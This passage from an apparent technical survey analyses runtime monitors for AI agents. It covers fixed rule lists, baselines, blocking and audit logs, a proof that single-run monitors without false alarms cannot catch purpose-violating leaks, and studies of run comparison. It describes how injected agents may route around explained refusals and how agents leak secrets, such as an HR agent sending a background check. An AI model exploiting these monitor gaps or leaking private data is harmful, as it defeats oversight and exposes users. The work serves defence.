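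The advantage of such a monitor is that it can detect attacks nobody predicted. A learned baseline might catch a case like the retail agent Banerjee describes, which combined two ordinary permissions in an unforeseen way.

One objection is that people also want agents to combine tools and data in unforeseen ways. An assistant that has always summarized three records may need an annex, a currency conversion and a second reviewer this month. A monitor that treats these additions as an attack would make the assistant about as inflexible as the reporting program it replaced.

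Evidence from the rule-based systems supports the objection, at least against fixed lists of expected steps. In VIGIL's test, Progent flagged 47 of 80 harmless runs because its lists did not include every safe command. Removing ToolFence's procedure for approving unforeseen steps reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% the agent completed without any defense.

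Familiar behavior can also be harmful. An email to Bob may be harmful even if it matches hundreds of earlier ones, and a monitor that keeps learning from live runs may come to classify repeated small leaks as normal.

A baseline is better used to select actions for review, with rules setting what the agent may do. The baseline should also focus on the effects of actions. A new outside recipient should prompt review even if the agent reached it through a familiar sequence of tools, but a new order of harmless reads need not. Rules about effects, such as "Salary data must not leave the office", likewise apply whether the sequence is familiar or new.

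### What happens after a violation

Schneider's monitor ends the run. *More Enforceable Security Policies* analyses monitors that can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert actions of their own. A monitor for the office assistant might drop the message to Bob, or send a draft to the reviewer before releasing it to Alice.

Blocking one call is often enough, especially if the monitor explains why. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on simulated airline customer service, where agents had to follow detailed rules on refunds and cancellations. With FORGE, the average share of tasks completed rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, because agents could correct a refused call. Most of the gain came from GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse. In another test, agents without FORGE made 40 unapproved requests for drug data in 15 runs. With FORGE, none went through, because agents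 obtained approval after the first refusal and tried again.

Explaining a refusal can also help an agent that is following an attacker's instructions find another way to carry them out. The history should therefore include refusals. The monitors in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* don't change state when they refuse a request, so they cannot tell a repeated attempt from a first one.

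Pausing to ask a person makes sense when only that person has the missing information, such as whether Alice's new address is genuine. Pausing for every unusual sequence works poorly because people approve most of what they see. SEAgent blocks the action unless the user chooses to allow it, but one option creates a permanent exception for that pattern.

Narrowing the grant works when the agent can still do useful work safely. For example, after the assistant reads a suspicious record, the host could withdraw its access to mail and the hosted formatter but let it finish the draft. The host must also apply these limits to any agent that receives the draft, or the assistant could have that agent send it.

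Ending the session is the safest response if the agent keeps trying to get around refusals or if the monitor's record is no longer reliable, but it may leave work half done. VIGIL suggests restoring the agent's isolated workspace to an earlier state, which can undo changes to files there but cannot recall a sent email. Before anyone restarts the task, the host must also check whether pending actions went through, or the new session may repeat them.

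### Records for a later investigation

When a monitor misses something, investigators can use its history as evidence. A conventional log might show that the assistant opened the annex at 10:02 and used the formatter at 10:09, but not whether the uploaded table contained anything from the annex.

Provenance records answer that question by connecting data to its sources and later uses. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a review of research on such records, recommends storing the tool an agent selected, its definition, the arguments, the result, and whatever later used that result. An investigator can then follow table 3 from the annex to the formatter, and from the formatter's reply to the summary. If a source turns out to be false, the investigator can use the same records to find which other documents need correcting.

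An investigator also needs the policy and the grant that applied at the time. Without them, the investigator can tell that the assistant sent the table, but not whether the monitor failed or someone had allowed it. FORGE can return the derivation behind a refusal, and VIGIL identifies the offending action, so the investigator does not have to reconstruct the decision.

The agent must not be able to edit this record or replace it with its own account, so VIGIL relies on a separate collector. Even a trustworthy collector leaves gaps where data passes through a script or a remote service. *PACE* compares the arguments of later calls with values it has already recorded, so it doesn't have to follow the data through every program. This should work well for a salary copied exactly, but less well for one the agent has rounded or described in a sentence.

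A complete record is also sensitive. If the log stores every argument and result, anyone who can read it can read the salary table. The office could instead log the table's fingerprint and store its contents under the annex's own restrictions. The formatter's owner will have a separate log, and unless both logs include the same identifier for the request, an investigator may not be able to tell what happened to the table after it left the office.

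## What no monitor of a single run can detect

Even a complete record of a run may not show why an agent chose one permitted action over another. To find out, an investigator sometimes has to know what the agent would have done if a secret had been different.

Pandey and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that has to find a time for a team meeting. The user lets it tell others when she is free or busy, but not why she is busy. The assistant can read her whole calendar, including the reasons. Consider two versions of that calendar:

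| | Calendar A | Calendar B |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Reason for a busy slot | ordinary meeting | confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

In both runs, the assistant collects the calendar entries, works out the free slots and reports one of them. The slot it offers is free, and the message contains nothing about an interview. But the interview changed which slot the assistant offered, so a colleague who knows how it usually chooses slots could infer from slot 11 that the user has something confidential in her calendar.

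A person who saw only the second run could not tell whether anything was wrong. The assistant might have picked slot 11 because of the interview, because of an instruction planted in an invitation, or arbitrarily from two free slots.

### Properties of sets of runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes rules about single runs from rules about whole systems. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if every run it can produce is in that set. Schneider's rule against sending anything after reading a file is a trace property, because it can be checked one run at a time.

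A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *sets* of runs. A system satisfies it if the full set of runs the system can produce is one of those sets. For example, a company might promise a mean response time below one second across all runs. One slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast enough, so nobody can tell from that run alone whether the company has kept its promise.

Noninterference, the rule that secret inputs must not affect public results, is the best-known hyperproperty in security. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it in 1982. Two runs with the same public inputs but different public outputs are enough to prove a violation, so researchers call noninterference a 2-safety property.

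### The purpose condition

Strict noninterference would stop the scheduling assistant from doing its job, because the free slots themselves come from a private calendar. Pandey and colleagues therefore use a condition that lets some private information influence the result. For a run *t*, it uses three quantities:

- low(*t*) is the declared purpose and any other public input.
- hi(*t*) is the sensitive context the agent can read, such as the calendar.
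- obs(*t*) is what the agent discloses.

The function *D* selects the part of the sensitive context that the purpose allows to influence the disclosure. In the example, this is whether each slot is free or busy. The function α selects the features of a disclosure that matter to the policy, which here are the slots offered, any reason or label attached to them, the level of detail and the recipient.

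A set of runs satisfies the purpose condition if, for every two runs *t* and *t*′ in the set,

low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)) imply α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′)).

The condition requires two runs with the same public input and the same authorized information to disclose the same thing. The two calendars have the same free slots and the request is the same, but the assistant offers slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in the other, so the pair of runs violates the condition.

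### Why a careful monitor must stay silent

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this condition. The proof takes four steps:

1. Imagine an assistant that can produce only one run, *t*. Any comparison between its runs compares *t* with itself.
2. A run always discloses the same thing as itself, so this assistant satisfies the condition.
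3. If the monitor flags *t*, it also flags this compliant assistant, which is a false alarm.
4. The same argument applies to every possible run. A monitor with no false alarms therefore cannot flag any run, and so it detects no violation.

For example, an assistant that offers slot 11 regardless of the reasons in the calendar leaks nothing about them. A monitor that flags slot 11 to catch the leaking assistant would also flag this one. Using a more capable model as the monitor doesn't help, because the proof holds however the monitor decides.

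The proof is short because it follows mostly from a strict definition. Suppose the assistant writes in its reasoning that it is avoiding slot 10 because of the interview. Most people would want an alarm, but under the definition that alarm would be false, since an assistant that could produce only that run would comply. A monitor that reads such reasoning may be useful even though it doesn't meet the theorem's standard.

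The result also applies only when the agent has a choice that the authorized information leaves open. The office could instead require the assistant to offer the earliest free slot. A monitor with access to the free slots could then enforce the rule in a single run, and the interview could no longer influence the offer. A fixed rule like this works for simple choices, but it removes the flexibility people want from an agent in more complicated ones.

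Monitors that accept some false alarms can do better, and Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how much better. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of leaking runs a monitor blocks and the share of harmless runs it approves. Guessing gives 50%. For any monitor of single runs, balanced accuracy is at most

½ + ½ TV(*P*₀, *P*₁),

where *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the probability distributions of harmless and leaking runs. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

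Suppose a harmless assistant offers slot 11 in 10% of runs and a leaking one offers it in 50%. The distance between the two distributions is 0.4, so if both kinds of run are equally common, no monitor of single runs can exceed 70% accuracy. A monitor that blocks every offer of slot 11 reaches that limit, because it blocks half the leaking runs and approves 90% of the harmless ones. If both assistants offer slot 11 equally often, no such monitor can do better than guessing.

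### A ladder of monitors

Pandey and colleagues rank monitors by how much information they can use. Each level in their ladder has everything below it plus one more kind of information. They divide the five parts of their global policy into eight classes of failure, then place six published mechanisms on the ladder:

| Level | Information it adds | Mechanisms placed there | Classes covered (of 8) |
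|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | none beyond the current action | approval of each tool call | 0 |
| P1 | an estimate of the user's intent | Task Shield | 1 |
| P2 | information-flow labels and a purpose label | | 2 |
| P3 | a graph of where data came from | RTBAS | 3 |
| P4 | consent for each action | | 4 |
| P5 | delegated authority and whether it is still valid | CaMeL | 5 |
| P5+ | running totals for intent and consent | | 6 |
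| P6 | transfers of data between domains | Fides, SAFEFLOW | 7 |
| P7 | other runs of the same agent | none | 8 |

RTBAS and SAFEFLOW are labeling systems for agents, like CaMeL and Fides. At P6, a monitor must accept some false alarms to cover one class, the visible flow of labeled data. The class that stays uncovered until P7 is the scheduling assistant's failure, in which the agent's disclosure depends on something its purpose excludes.

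Pandey and colleagues placed the mechanisms according to their published designs, without running them. They assumed each design was implemented correctly, so a bug could make a real system perform worse than the table suggests. Running the systems could not add the missing class unless a system compared runs or accepted false alarms. The number and order of the levels up to P6 depend on how the researchers divided the failures, but the gap before P7 does not.

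Six mechanisms are also a small sample, and at least one published defense outside it compares runs. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects prompt injection by running the agent again with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes a similar tool call in both runs, the call probably came from text the agent had read, so MELON raises an alarm. This requires an extra model call at each step. MELON tests whether an action depends on the user's request, so it would not detect that an offer depends on a hidden interview.

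### Nine judges and a second run

To test the gap, Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to judge the scheduling assistant's actions. They used ten variations of the scenario, three times each. The models first judged each step of the violating runs separately, then an overt violation in which the assistant forwarded information to an outsider, and finally the two scheduling runs together.

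| Judge | Blocked a step of the violating runs (of 30) | Blocked the overt violation (of 30) | Flagged the two runs together (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 | 30 | 17 |
| Each of the other seven | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Kimi also blocked 1 of 30 harmless controls, so its three blocks look more like general caution than detection. The 30 overt violations show that the judges would refuse an action when they had evidence against it. Llama's result shows that a model can be given both runs and still miss the difference.

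The judges flagged none of the single runs, as the theorem predicts for a judge that avoids false alarms. Their success with two runs is more informative, but the researchers had already matched the pair for them. The published results also give no false-alarm rate on harmless pairs, so they don't show how useful such a judge would be in practice.

A monitor might predict the second run instead of carrying it out. Xu tested this with nine models that had to decide whether a service had given a customer someone else's personal details. In the main test, genuine and leaked values came from the same pool, so a single reply contained no evidence either way. The models scored 50.5% on single replies and 50.4% when they also predicted a second run. Their predicted reply matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, mostly because they repeated the value they had just read.

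When the models received an actual second run, their balanced accuracy rose to 65.8%, and an explicit rule for comparing the runs raised it to 90.0%. The models also missed evidence available in a single reply. In a version where the leaked value was obviously of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, they averaged 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%.

### Whether agents leak this way

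The theorem describes what monitors can detect, not how often agents fail, so Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the scheduling task. They kept the free and busy slots fixed and changed only the hidden reason. They checked that the model usually shared a time, because a model that refused could not leak the reason through its choice of slot. They found no leak in 80 trials, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 3.7% (95% confidence).

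The researchers' first analysis found a statistically significant leak, but when they read the outputs, they saw that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their program had been counting a word that appeared more often in one condition because the phrasing differed. This difference did not count as a disclosure under their α, so they removed the result.

That correction depends on choosing the right α. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that private information in a model's context can measurably affect its ordinary answers, even when the model refuses to reveal that information directly. The effect appeared in most of the eight commercial models tested, including Sonnet 4.6, and was strongest in tasks about numbers and nearly absent in open-ended ones. The scheduling audit measured a different kind of output,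 so these results don't contradict it, but they make it risky to assume that a model leaks nothing because its chosen slots stay the same.

People also have to choose *D*. The scheduling assistant's *D* excludes every reason for a busy slot, but a user might want the assistant to consider whether she can move a meeting. If she adds that fact to the authorized information, an offer that depends on it no longer violates the condition. The theorem holds for any choice of *D* and α, but a poor choice makes an auditor flag harmless behavior or miss disclosures that matter.

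Agents also still leak information in ways that anyone can see in a single run. In an example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), an HR employee asks an agent using GPT-6 Astra to send an update about a job candidate. The agent finds a sensitive background check and unnecessarily sends it to the hiring manager. A company that cannot yet stop this kind of leak would probably gain more from labels and recipient checks than from comparing runs.

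### Accepting false alarms, auditing or comparing

Anyone who wants to detect violations of the purpose condition has three options, according to Pandey and colleagues.

One option is to accept false alarms. A monitor like the two-state automaton could block every outside message after the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar, but it would then block almost every useful reply. Having a person review the alarms would let some of those replies through, but the reviewer would have the same evidence as the monitor.

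An organisation can instead audit the agent offline with test calendars that differ only in their secrets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a similar test for attacks, which looks for an observation that differs between two runs with different secrets but the same attacker input. The paper also compares the agent with a reference plan for the task. If the plan behaves the same with both secrets and the agent doesn't, the leak comes from the agent rather than the task. An audit can reveal a pattern before deployment but cannot stop a particular message later.

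The remaining option is to compare runs while the agent works. Before the assistant sends its offer, the host could replace the interview with an ordinary meeting, run the assistant again and compare the two offers. The second run does not have to send anything. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defense against prompt injection, replays an agent from a saved state, reusing earlier tool results and not executing the calls the model proposes.

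The host still has to decide which secrets to change. In *CascadeLedger*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in systems that send a question to a small language model and pay for a larger one only if necessary. The program that chooses the model must not use an answer before the system has paid for it. They replayed the program's decisions, changing one hidden item at a time and keeping everything else the same, including the random draws. Their audit caught 99.8% of hidden reads missing from the logs and raised no false alarms on clean runs. A clean result covers only the changes they tried, so replacing an interview with a meeting would not reveal whether the assistant reacts to a medical appointment.

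The comparison must also be neither too narrow nor too broad. Xu tested replies that could leak through either the requested detail or an incidental remark:

| What the monitor compared | Leaks caught in the requested detail | Leaks caught in the remark | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested detail only | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Any difference | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

For the scheduling assistant, comparing only the slots would take little work and cause few false alarms, but it would miss a hint about the interview in the accompanying sentence.

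### When the agent chooses at random

Because a language model's answers vary, two runs can differ even when no secret has influenced them. If an assistant picks slot 10 or 11 at random with equal probability, two of its runs will offer different slots half the time. Such a pair would count as a violation under the purpose condition, even though nobody could learn anything about the interview from the difference.

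For a random agent, the condition therefore has to concern probabilities, as the theorem about LLMbda does. Let *Y* be the policy-relevant part of the disclosure and *H* the information the purpose excludes. The requirement becomes

*Y* ⊥ *H* | low, *D*(hi),

which means that once the public input and the authorized information are fixed, the excluded information must not change the probability of any disclosure. The assistant may offer slot 11 half the time, but it has to do so with both calendars. *PACE* uses a looser version that permits a small difference δ, but only as a standard for comparison, not as something it guarantees.

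One run cannot show whether an agent meets this requirement. An offer of slot 11 could come from an assistant that chooses it half the time with either calendar, or from one that chooses it 40% of the time with calendar A and 60% with calendar B. Many runs can distinguish these two assistants with high confidence. But no finite number of runs can rule out every leak, because the difference between the calendars could always be smaller than the test can detect.

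The number of runs needed for each calendar grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the difference in probability. Finding a difference of 1 percentage point takes about 100 times as many runs as finding one of 10 points. That many runs may be practical in an audit, but not before every message. Fixing the random draws, as Hu and colleagues did, makes any remaining difference easier to attribute to the secret, but an office using a hosted model may not be able to fix them.

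### Generating the message without the secret

The office can avoid these detection problems by keeping the secret from the model that writes the message. An ordinary program could turn the calendar into a list of free and busy slots, and a model with access only to that list and the request could choose a time. The interview could not then influence the offer.

This is a simple form of secure multi-execution, which Devriese and Piessens developed for conventional programs in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010). The system runs a program once for each level of secrecy. With two levels, the public run receives a blank or default value in place of every secret, and the private run receives everything. Only the public run may produce public output. The public output therefore cannot depend on the secrets, as *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (2021) points out.

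If a program already satisfied noninterference and its run finishes, its outputs stay the same. If it would have leaked a secret, the public run continues with the default value in place of the secret. For example, a program that sends private text to a website's statistics service would instead send a request based on the default value. The free slots in the calendar example are derived from secrets, so a strict version of the method would withhold them too. *Secure Multi-Execution*, by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, extends the method to allow permitted releases of this kind.

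Devriese and Piessens tested the method on eight JavaScript programs with two levels of secrecy. Running the levels one after the other made most programs take roughly twice as long or longer but used little extra memory. Running them in parallel made most programs take only 2–25% longer but used 50–100% more memory. One program ran faster because the two runs could wait for different inputs at the same time.

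An agent would need additional model calls for the second run, which could add more overhead than the extra computing in those tests. The private run also must not decide when the public run starts or what request it receives, because either could disclose the secret. Random choices are less of a problem, since the public run has no secret to reveal, whatever the outcome. But Devriese and Piessens proved their result only for deterministic programs and left the proof for programs that make random choices to later work.

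The method also prevents the assistant from using the secret to help the user. She might want an hour free before her interview, but an assistant that cannot read about the interview cannot plan for that. She could mark that hour as busy herself, and the assistant would then disclose only that she is unavailable.
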